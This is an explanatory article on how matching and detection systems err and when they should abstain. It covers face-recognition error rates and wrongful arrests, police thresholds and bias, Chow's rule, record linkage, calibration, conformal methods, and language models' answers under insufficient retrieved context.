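FNIR is 1 minus recall, and FPIR is q in the formula for whether a match is right. Raising the threshold pushes FPIR towards 0 and FNIR towards 1, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

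In NIST's July 2024 results, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The article describes this as NEC's systems identifying people correctly 99.85% of the time, but that holds only for people in the gallery. The figures are still impressive, because an FPIR of 0.1% with a gallery of 12 million would require about one false match per 12 billion comparisons under the independence formula.

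More recent announcements tend to be incomplete. In March 2025 the company Keyless reported that 99.93% of searches in one investigation test ranked the right person first. The test compared webcam images with a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. It had no threshold and the figure covers only people in the gallery, so it doesn't show what the software does with anyone else. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, but its rank doesn't show how often its software makes errors.

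Surveillance images are usually much worse than the photographs in these tests. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems with near-perfect accuracy on good photographs can have an FPIR above 20% when image quality is poor. FPIR also varies between demographic groups, by a factor of 10 or even 100 according to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*. FNIR varies far less. A single published FPIR can therefore be much too low for a particular search.

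### Unfamiliar inputs and similar documents

Detectors that assign labels have a related problem with objects unlike any in their training data. Many of them convert a raw score z for each label into a confidence with a function called softmax:

confidence in label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + ... + e^(z_K))

The confidences for all the labels always add up to 100%. Suppose a program's only labels are "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", and a camera picks up a horse. If the raw scores are 6 for pedestrian, 1 for bicycle and 0 for car, the program labels the horse a pedestrian with 99% confidence. This means only that "pedestrian" fits much better than the other two labels. The calculation doesn't measure whether any label fits well. Doubling all three scores would raise the confidence above 99.99%.

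Softmax confidence is meant to be the probability that the model's answer is correct. It can be a reasonable estimate on inputs like those in training, but on unfamiliar inputs the developer has no evidence about how often the model is right.

In a document search, the equivalent of a look-alike is a passage about a similar but different entity. Suppose the employee asking about parental leave works for her company's Irish subsidiary, and the collection contains only the British subsidiary's policy. The search may score that policy very highly, because it covers parental leave, eligibility and pay in much the same words as an Irish policy would, and one country name changes a passage's vector very little. The passage may state the British entitlement correctly, but it is the wrong source for her question.

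Wrong matches are more likely in larger document collections, as in larger galleries, because each additional subsidiary, product version or year of policies adds similar documents that could rank first when the right one is missing.

### The arrests of Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps

On 2 April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met at a supermarket. Investigators ran surveillance footage from the car park through face search software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife said officers told her he was an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The buyer and his brother, who had been at the sale, separately picked Richardson out of a photo line-up.

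Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced time cards showing that he was at work, about 400 miles away, when the sale took place. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

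The sheriff's office replied that it was incorrect to assume the software had been the deciding factor. In a statement printed in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the office cited the two line-ups and said both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. The State Attorney's Office said the 85% match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

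The sheriff's statement also calls the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". With this wording, readers can easily mistake how alike two faces look for the probability that they belong to the same person. The same office's software had earlier returned Robert Dillon as a 93% match in a case of attempted child abduction, and prosecutors dropped that case too. Estimating how often such scores are wrong would also require a count of the correct matches with similar scores, but these two errors show that a suspect who lives hundreds of miles away can still receive a high score.

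The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on Dillon's behalf in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The defendants include the Jacksonville Beach police, who arrested him. Neither Action News Jax nor Reason reports a lawsuit by Richardson.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In April and May 2025, a woman used false identity documents to withdraw money from banks in Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the fake IDs through face search software, which returned a social media photo of Lipps. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and officers arrested her on 14 July.

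Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance photographs for the face search, according to Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. Zibolski said the photograph on a fake ID might not show the person using it. Even a search that correctly identified the person pictured could therefore have led detectives to someone who had nothing to do with the fraud.

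Bank records showed that Lipps was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she went free on Christmas Eve. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations in an earlier, unrelated case. Fargo police have since stopped using information from West Fargo's system.

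Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she alleges Fargo police treated the search result as probable cause without corroborating evidence. She also alleges that the West Fargo investigator had the same lead and did not seek a warrant.

The city and Heck have since answered that the arrest may have been wrong but that they broke no law, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They say other agencies ran the searches and investigators also used other methods. They deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified, and they claim several forms of legal immunity. The city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on face searches. Biometric Update thinks the city has a fair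 chance of winning, because guidance on using the technology responsibly doesn't create a legal duty.

### Why a line-up doesn't independently confirm a face search

In Richardson's case the police appeared to have three pieces of evidence: a face match and two witnesses. The ACLU argues in Dillon's lawsuit that a line-up held after a face search doesn't separately confirm the match. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the person on camera, so if the match is false, the line-up contains an innocent man who looks like the culprit. Police then add "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent, chosen because they resemble the candidate. Even so, he may well be the only person in the line-up who closely resembles the culprit.

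The strength of an identification depends on a ratio:

P(witness picks the candidate, if guilty) / P(witness picks the candidate, if innocent)

When a witness picks a candidate, the odds that he is guilty are multiplied by the probability that the witness would pick him if he were guilty, divided by the probability that the witness would pick him if he were innocent. Selecting a candidate because he resembles the culprit raises the second probability without changing the first, so the same identification is weaker evidence of guilt.

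Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students. For each line-up, a student first learned a "culprit's" face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. After a break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and could pick one or none. Some line-ups included the culprit, and in the others the researchers replaced him with the top-ranked wrong person from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs.

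When the culprit was present, students picked him about 55% of the time. The table shows how often they picked someone when he was absent. The filler column shows all filler choices divided by five, and the last column shows 55% divided by the rate for the look-alike.

| Photographs searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked an average filler | Strength of an identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 6.7 |
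| 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3 |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 2.7 |

If police start with a 50% chance that the candidate is guilty, an identification raises it to 87% after the smallest search but only 73% after the largest. Students who picked someone after the largest search were also slightly more confident on average than those who picked someone after the smaller searches, although the difference from the 500-photograph condition could easily be due to chance.

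The experiment used only six look-alikes from the largest gallery, so one or two striking resemblances could have produced much of the effect. The significance tests treat every line-up as a separate observation, so they don't account for this. All the photographs showed Black men, and sorting pictures is a poor substitute for witnessing a crime. But the experiment may also understate the effect, because the fillers resembled the culprit to some degree, which should have made these line-ups fairer than the kind the ACLU describes, and because police galleries can be a thousand times larger.

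The sheriff's office reasonably points to the 30 minutes the witnesses spent talking with the seller, which should make them better at rejecting a look-alike than someone who only glimpsed him. But the second witness's identification adds less evidence than the first, because both witnesses saw a photograph of the same man, and a resemblance that misled one could also mislead the other. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would overstate the case against Richardson.

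Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used a face search to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. This rule makes sense even if line-ups after face searches retain some value, because it forces police to look for a different kind of evidence before a line-up could lead a witness to remember the suspect's face as the culprit's.

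### Checking whether the right entry exists

The simplest check on a match is its margin, the difference between the scores of the two best-matching people. If they score 0.62 and 0.61, the search has barely distinguished them, and the system should not report the first as a definite match. The margin must compare different people, because otherwise a second photograph of the right person would make a good match look doubtful.

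A large margin over the second-best match doesn't show that the right person is in the gallery. If the culprit is absent but his brother is present, the brother may score far above everyone else. A correct match can also have a small margin, for example when someone is in the gallery under two names. The same happens in document search. A search for the Irish leave policy may rank the British one first by a wide margin because the Irish one is missing, and if there are two copies of the Irish policy, the margin between them will be almost zero.

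Bhatta and colleagues check a face match by looking at where the candidate's other photographs rank. These should also rank near the top if the match is right, but much lower if the candidate ranked first only because his beard and the lighting happened to match the probe. In an early test on white women with clear photographs, a match was right about 85% of the time when the candidate's other photograph ranked second. The researchers ran every search once with the right person in the gallery and once without, so the figure would be lower where most searches are for people outside the gallery. Their final method needs four photographs of each candidate, and with an older face recognition network and poor probes, the ranks largely stopped distinguishing right matches from wrong ones.

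Pangelinan and colleagues ran each probe through ten versions of one face recognition network and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. The idea is that the right person should come first consistently, whereas different versions tend to find different look-alikes. The table gives results for a gallery of 12,926 people with one photograph each.

| Probe | Versions that must agree | Accepted when the person was in the gallery | Rejected when the person was not |
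|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 2 | 100% | 64.8% |
| Clear photograph | 10 | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 10 | 78.1% | 96.4% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 10 | 27.7% | 98.1% |

This approach worked much better than a threshold chosen in advance on clear photographs, with which the system recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery under the worst conditions. On poor images, this approach was about as accurate overall as a threshold re-tuned for every condition. No police force could do that re-tuning, because it would need to know the correct answers first.

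Even so, all ten versions returned the same wrong person in 5.7% of searches with a clear photograph of someone outside the gallery. The versions had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values, so they probably share many weaknesses. If one search in ten were for a person in the gallery, about a third of unanimous matches would be wrong. The test also used far smaller galleries than police do.

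Other methods test whether an input lies outside the range of the training data. One approach adds an "unknown" option to a classifier's labels and estimates its probability from how extreme the scores are. Another trains the network to give low confidence to examples of unknown things. Pangelinan and colleagues explain that developers have to choose those examples, and the unknowns that cause trouble later are the ones nobody thought to include. These methods also can't catch a false match on a familiar kind of input, such as a clear, well-lit photograph of someone who isn't in the gallery, because the network was trained on similar images.

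### Evidence with a different source

The most reliable check is evidence that would probably be different if the match were wrong. Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records were evidence of this kind because they did not depend on either person's appearance. Both sets of records existed before the arrests, and a request to an employer or a bank might have prevented months in jail.

Evidence that appears independent can still depend on the match. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge of the Lipps case appears to have compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts. This comparison might have exposed a poor match, but a close look-alike would pass it for the same reason she passed the search. Similarly, running the same probe through another company's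 software can catch errors specific to the first program, but not the error of using a fake ID's photograph as the probe.

Independent evidence has limits too. A suspect may have no time cards or bank transactions for the day of the crime, and the lack of an alibi is weak evidence of guilt, since many innocent people couldn't prove where they were on an ordinary afternoon. Records can be wrong or belong to someone else with the same name. Investigators who already believe the match may interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, so it helps if they write down beforehand what would count against it.

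The same test applies to documents and alarms. Five passages that agree about parental leave are no better evidence than one if all five come from the British policy, or if four were copied from the first. To check that the policy applies to the employee, the chatbot should compare the subsidiary named in the document with the one in her personnel record. This check fails if either is out of date. If the image in a gun alert is ambiguous, a second reviewer will see the same ambiguity as the first. Another camera with a different view of the person's hands would provide better evidence, if there is one.

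## Setting thresholds and adding the answer "cannot tell"

Some doubt usually remains after every check, so someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a system reports a match. Most systems use a single threshold, and moving it can reduce false matches or silent misses but not both.

### The threshold on the UK police database

UK police identify suspects by searching about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a gallery of about 180,000, and 3,914 searches for people who did not. The last column below compares each threshold with the one in the row above, assuming equal numbers of the two kinds of search.

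| Threshold | Found the right person | Returned someone when the person was absent | Extra false matches per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds very few false matches, but lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 adds about 65 for each additional correct match. These thresholds don't carry over to other software. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, some live face recognition cameras use a threshold of 0.6, and 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts at that setting in 2024–25 were correct.

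Error rates also differed by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software returned someone in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that police chiefs had known the technology was biased since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, had raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer investigative leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (Biometric Update), which summarises a later inspection, reports that the NPCC both told chief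 constables about the higher threshold and lowered it again in November 2024.

Wilding and Boffey also write that the software produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at certain settings. This is correct at a threshold of 0.80. Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio to about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, but widens the gap in percentage points.

Police make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test. At that volume, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches a month with a result, but it doesn't show how many of the lost results were right. If the NPCC had moved the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and police photographs were as clear as those in the test, correct matches would have fallen by only about 7%. At least 41 of the original 56 percentage points would then have been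 false matches. Real surveillance images are usually worse, so correct matches score lower and a higher threshold removes more of them. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors found that both false positives and successful matches fell. Police could have estimated how many good leads they were losing by following up a random sample of the results that the higher threshold removed.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, replied that it took the findings seriously, that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, and that trained officers review every result. Neither it nor the NPCC would say what threshold police were using. According to the *Summary*, the software finds the right person over 99% of the time at the police setting if that person is in the gallery. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, since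 the software found the right person only 97.4% of the time at 0.85. The false match rate in the test would then be at least about 2.7%, and the real database is roughly a hundred times larger than the test gallery.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than the reply suggests. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to NPCC documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The new algorithm has also taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the government expected operational tests early in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using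 facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to adopt it from next year.

Even at the higher threshold of 0.90, the software would not have performed equally well for every group. In the test it produced no false matches, but it found 97.9% of the Asian people, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people who were in the gallery. The inequality moved from false matches, which can lead police to investigate an innocent person, to misses, which can leave a victim's case unsolved.

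### Chow's rule

With two thresholds, a system can reduce both false matches and silent misses if someone deals with the abstentions. Suppose the police software reported a match for scores of 0.90 or above, nothing for scores below 0.80, and "cannot tell" for scores in between. On the test data, it would report a match for 91.9% of the people in the gallery, abstain on 7.1% and silently miss 1.0%. For people outside the gallery, it would report no false matches and abstain on 2.7%. If searches were split evenly between the two groups, about 5% would end in abstention.

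C. K. Chow worked out where to place such thresholds while studying machines that read printed characters. He published the rule in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. A wrong answer costs c_e, an abstention costs c_a and a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is then (1 − p)c_e, so the system should answer when

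(1 − p)c_e < c_a, or equivalently p > 1 − c_a/c_e

If a wrong answer about parental leave costs a company 20 times as much as passing the question to HR, the chatbot should answer only when it has more than a 95% chance of being right. Some tests of language models use the same arithmetic, deducting points for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know". If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile when its penalty is at least half the penalty for an error.

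Chow also showed how much error each further abstention removes. An input at the boundary would be answered wrongly with probability c_a/c_e. If that ratio is 0.2, abstaining on a further 1% of inputs near the boundary avoids errors on 0.2% of inputs and gives up right answers on 0.8%. If the ratio is 0.05, it avoids errors on only 0.05% and gives up right answers on 0.95%. As a system abstains more, it therefore gives up more right answers for each error it avoids.

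### When a miss costs more than a false match

Chow's basic rule gives every error the same cost, but missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a shadow. Let p now be the probability that the object is present. The system can report it, report nothing or abstain, with these expected costs:

- reporting it: (1 − p)c_false
- reporting nothing: p·c_miss
- abstaining: c_a

Abstaining is cheaper than reporting nothing when p is above c_a/c_miss, and cheaper than reporting the object when p is below 1 − c_a/c_false. The system should therefore abstain when

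c_a/c_miss < p < 1 − c_a/c_false

With a cost of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false match and 1 for an abstention, the limits are 0.01 and 0.90.

| Probability that the object is present | Cost of reporting it | Cost of reporting nothing | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.95 | 0.5 | 1 | Report nothing |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 5 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 1 | Abstain |
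| 0.95 | 0.5 | 95 | 1 | Report it |

The range is wide because abstaining is so cheap here. As c_a rises, the two limits move towards each other, and they meet when

c_a = (c_miss × c_false) / (c_miss + c_false)

Abstaining is never worthwhile if its cost is at least c_miss × c_false/(c_miss + c_false), which is about 9.1 when c_miss is 100 and c_false is 10. A system that can't abstain should report an object whenever the probability p that the object is present is above c_false/(c_miss + c_false), or about 0.09 here.

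Nobody can say exactly how bad it is to miss a gun, but we can use the rule to work out what a given threshold implies. Omnilert sends doubtful images to human reviewers, so many of its alerts work like abstentions. Sending an image with a 1% chance of showing a gun makes sense only if missing a gun is more than 100 times as bad as having someone review an image. Most people would accept that ratio for a school. Sending armed police has far more serious consequences than a review, so it requires a much higher probability of a gun.

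How researchers score abstentions can also determine whether abstaining appears to help. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that abstaining more often lowers error under attack and raises it on ordinary inputs, but it counts an abstention as an error only on ordinary inputs.

### Record linkage

Government statisticians had a similar problem deciding whether two records, such as a census form and a hospital file, belonged to the same person. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's national statistics office, set out a method with three answers: link, possible link and non-link. A clerk reviews the possible links.

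The method compares the two records field by field. For each field, m is the probability that the records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

In an invented example, two files each list 10,000 people, and 5,000 people appear in both, so only one in 20,000 of the possible pairs of records is a true link. The value of m is 0.95 for surname, 0.98 for birth year and 0.80 for postcode, which is lower because people move house. The values of u for the same fields are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.001. The answers in the table use the limits of 0.01 and 0.90 from the cost example.

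| Surname | Birth year | Postcode | Combined ratio | Chance of a true link | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 3,724,000 | 99.5% | Link |
| Same | Same | Different | 932 | 4.5% | Possible link |
| Different | Same | Different | 0.5 | Less than 0.01% | Non-link |

A ratio of 932 sounds decisive, but there are so many wrong pairs that most pairs with this pattern belong to different people.

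Since the odds of a link are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio, two thresholds on the ratio are equivalent to two thresholds on p. Chow's rule requires the user to assign a loss to each outcome, whereas Fellegi and Sunter let the user choose the highest acceptable rates of false links and false non-links. They proved that their rule sends the fewest possible pairs to the clerk at those rates. An agency that can't assign a loss to a false link may still be able to say that it will accept a rate of one in a thousand.

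Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent among matching pairs of records and among non-matching pairs. Family members often share both a surname and a postcode, which breaks this assumption. The records of a father and son with the same first name can therefore receive far too high a probability of a match, much as a suspect's brother can in a face search.

### Turning scores into probabilities

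A detector's score is not a probability, so the operator needs to convert it using past cases with known answers before applying these rules. If a gun detector gave 400 past clips a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 20 of them showed a gun, a new clip in that range has about a 5% chance of showing one. With the penalties used above, the detector should abstain.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If half of a system's answers have 90% confidence and 70% of those are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% of those are right, the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 percentage points.

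A well-calibrated system isn't necessarily useful. If one clip in 1,000 shows a gun, a program that gives every clip a 0.1% chance of showing one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the clips with guns from the rest.

Calibration also depends on how common the object is. Suppose that an operator calibrates a face search on cases where the right person is in the gallery half the time, and police then use it where this is true only 10% of the time. If nothing else has changed, the correction is

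new odds = old odds × (new starting odds / old starting odds)

A stated confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds have fallen from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds are 1 to 1, and the real chance is 50%. To keep reporting only matches with at least a 90% chance of being right, the police would have to raise the minimum stated confidence from 90% to about 98.8%.

### Risk and coverage

An operator can also judge an abstaining system directly by how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong:

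coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers / inputs answered

Neither coverage nor selective risk is enough by itself, because a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing. A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage when the system abstains on its least confident answers first.

Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get three wrong. System A's errors are its fifth, eighth and tenth most confident answers, while System B's are its first, eighth and tenth.

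| Answers kept | Coverage | Selective risk of A | Selective risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The systems are equally accurate, and both improve when they abstain on their three least confident answers. Abstaining on more answers helps A but makes B worse, because B then withholds correct answers and keeps its most confident error. Averaged over all ten levels of coverage, selective risk is 13% for A and 34% for B. A system that ranked all three errors last would average 6%.

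Calibration usually can't fix B. If it only stretches or compresses the confidence scale, the answers stay in the same order, so the curve doesn't change. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot (2025) analyze the gap between real systems and a perfect ranking. They find that this kind of calibration does little to close the gap, and that a system needs scores that reorder its answers. They treat changed conditions as a separate source of loss.

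### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use past cases to guarantee an average error rate, even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. They give a set of answers that should include the right one, rather than a single answer.

Suppose a detector labels clips "gun" or "no gun", and the operator wants the system to return a set of labels that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. The operator takes 99 past clips with known labels and gives each a misfit score, which is 1 minus the detector's confidence in the right label. The operator then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If it is 0.7, the system keeps every label with a misfit of 0.7 or less, which means a confidence of at least 0.3. For a new clip with 90% confidence in "gun" and 10% in "no gun", the system keeps only "gun". For a clip with 60% and 40%, it keeps both labels,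 which amounts to "cannot tell".

The guarantee holds because, if the new clip is like the old ones, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when sorted with the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the operator uses the misfit at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

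The method assumes nothing about how the detector works, but it does assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable. This means their order carries no information, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool.

The 90%, which many authors call "coverage", refers to how often the set includes the right label. It isn't the share of inputs that the system answers, and it doesn't limit selective risk. For example, a system could return both labels for 800 of 1,000 clips, so those sets always include the right one. It could then give the other 200 clips a single label each and be wrong on 100 of them. The set would include the right label for 900 of the 1,000 clips, which meets the 90% guarantee, but half of the definite answers would be wrong. An operator who wants to limit errors among definite answers has to measure and control those errors directly.

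The guarantee also holds only on average, so the error rate for a subgroup can be far above the target. Suppose an operator of the police software used past searches to choose a threshold at which no more than 3% of searches for people absent from the database return anyone. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.80 meets this target with an overall rate of 2.7%, but the rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for White people.

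Setting a separate threshold for each group can give each its own guarantee, but the system then has to identify a person's group, which may be unclear from a blurred image. Each group also needs enough people to estimate its error rate. The test included only 60 Black women, and given the reported standard error, their false match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The rate would be even harder to estimate for smaller groups, such as young Black women in poor light. With limited data, no method can guarantee the error rate for every possible kind of input unless it makes further assumptions or gives sets of possible answers too large to be useful.

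### When conditions change

If an operator calibrates a detector on clear days and then uses it in fog, the conformal guarantee no longer holds, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. Thresholds set in other ways have the same weakness. For example, Pangelinan and colleagues chose a threshold using clear photographs, and with that threshold their face search missed nearly everyone in the gallery under the worst conditions.

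KGFP, the monitor that rejects images in which a detector has probably missed someone, made the opposite error on unfamiliar kinds of image, accepting many in which the detector had missed people. Under new conditions, a system can therefore reject nearly everything or accept far too much, and an operator can't tell in advance which will happen.

Some conformal methods can adjust to changing conditions. If an operator knows how much more common fog will be than it was in the past cases, one kind can give the foggy cases more weight, as long as there are some. Others loosen or tighten the threshold after each answer, depending on whether it was right. This works well for forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, because the true figure arrives a day later. It works less well for a gun detector, because nobody may ever learn that a student carried a hidden gun past the camera. The miss would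 then be counted as a success, and the method might loosen the threshold.

### Errors with high scores

Abstaining on low scores works only if errors tend to score lower than correct answers. Many errors do, such as those from blur or partly hidden objects. But the Jacksonville software's false match to Robert Dillon scored 93%, and a close look-alike in a clear photograph can score as high as the right person. Raising the upper threshold would remove lower-scoring correct matches before it removed the match to Dillon.

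These rules can also fail when a detector misses an object. In the test by Yatbaz and colleagues, using low top scores to identify a lidar detector's misses worked worse than chance. If a detector never proposes a candidate for a pedestrian, there is no score to compare with a threshold, so the system can abstain only if a separate monitor raises a warning.

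## What language models do when retrieved documents lack the answer or mislead

A retrieved passage can also score highly even if it lacks the answer or contains a wrong one. Before answering, the system therefore has to decide whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question and whether that information is correct.

Suppose the company's Irish subsidiary now gives employees 26 weeks of parental leave. The table shows three passages that a search for the Irish policy might return.

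| Passage | Sufficient? | Correct? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy, which gives 26 weeks | Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Instructions for booking leave, with no number of weeks | No | Yes | Search again or abstain |
| An undated copy of the old policy, which gives 18 weeks | Yes | No | Abstain |

A model can detect that the booking instructions are insufficient by comparing them with the question. Nothing in the old policy shows that it is out of date, so the model needs information from another source to detect that error.

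### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that a question and its retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if there is an answer that is plausible given the text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the old leave policy counts as sufficient context. Text that appears sufficient but supports a wrong answer is misleading context.

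Under the definition, a text can be sufficient if a model must combine up to four facts, but not if it must assume connections that are missing from the text. A text that states only that Bob's mother comes from New York is insufficient to show where Bob was born. It would be sufficient if it also stated that his mother is Alice and that Alice gave birth to all her children in New York. Ambiguous text is insufficient unless something else in it resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country he lives in, because Texas also has a Paris, but a further sentence about his train journey from Paris to Marseille would.

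Joren and colleagues then looked for an automatic rater, a language model that labels each question and text as sufficient or insufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases (95% confidence interval about 87% to 96%). The rater doesn't need the right answer, so a running system can use it. A simpler test, which checks whether the text contains the right answer, agreed with the human labels 81% of the time but works only when the answer is already available.

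### Answers without enough evidence

The researchers used the rater to sort questions from three public test sets. One of them, Musique, has questions that require two to four facts. The text supplied with Musique was insufficient for 55.4% of its questions.

Three large commercial models abstained less often when they received documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
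|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Models can reasonably abstain less when they have documents, which let them answer questions that they couldn't answer before. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Even when the text was sufficient, most of their failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

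Joren and colleagues give a full breakdown for two small open models. The last column below is selective risk, the share of answers that were wrong.

| Model on Musique | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 2.8% | 76.4% | 20.8% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% | 58% |
| Mistral 3 7B, no documents | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% | 91% |
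| Mistral 3 7B, with documents | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 67% |

With retrieved documents, Llama gave more wrong answers per hundred questions because it answered more of them, but each answer was more likely to be right. Retrieval therefore made it more reliable for someone who receives an answer and cares about selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, but less reliable for a company that has to correct every mistake.

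A system that abstained whenever the rater labeled the text insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the best models of 2024 still answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time in those cases. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, others came from facts that the model had learned in training, and in some cases the rater had wrongly labeled the text insufficient.

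Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, another set of questions that often need several facts, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of all questions. For Google's smaller Gemma 27B on Musique, it made no difference because the sufficiency label added no information beyond the model's confidence estimate.

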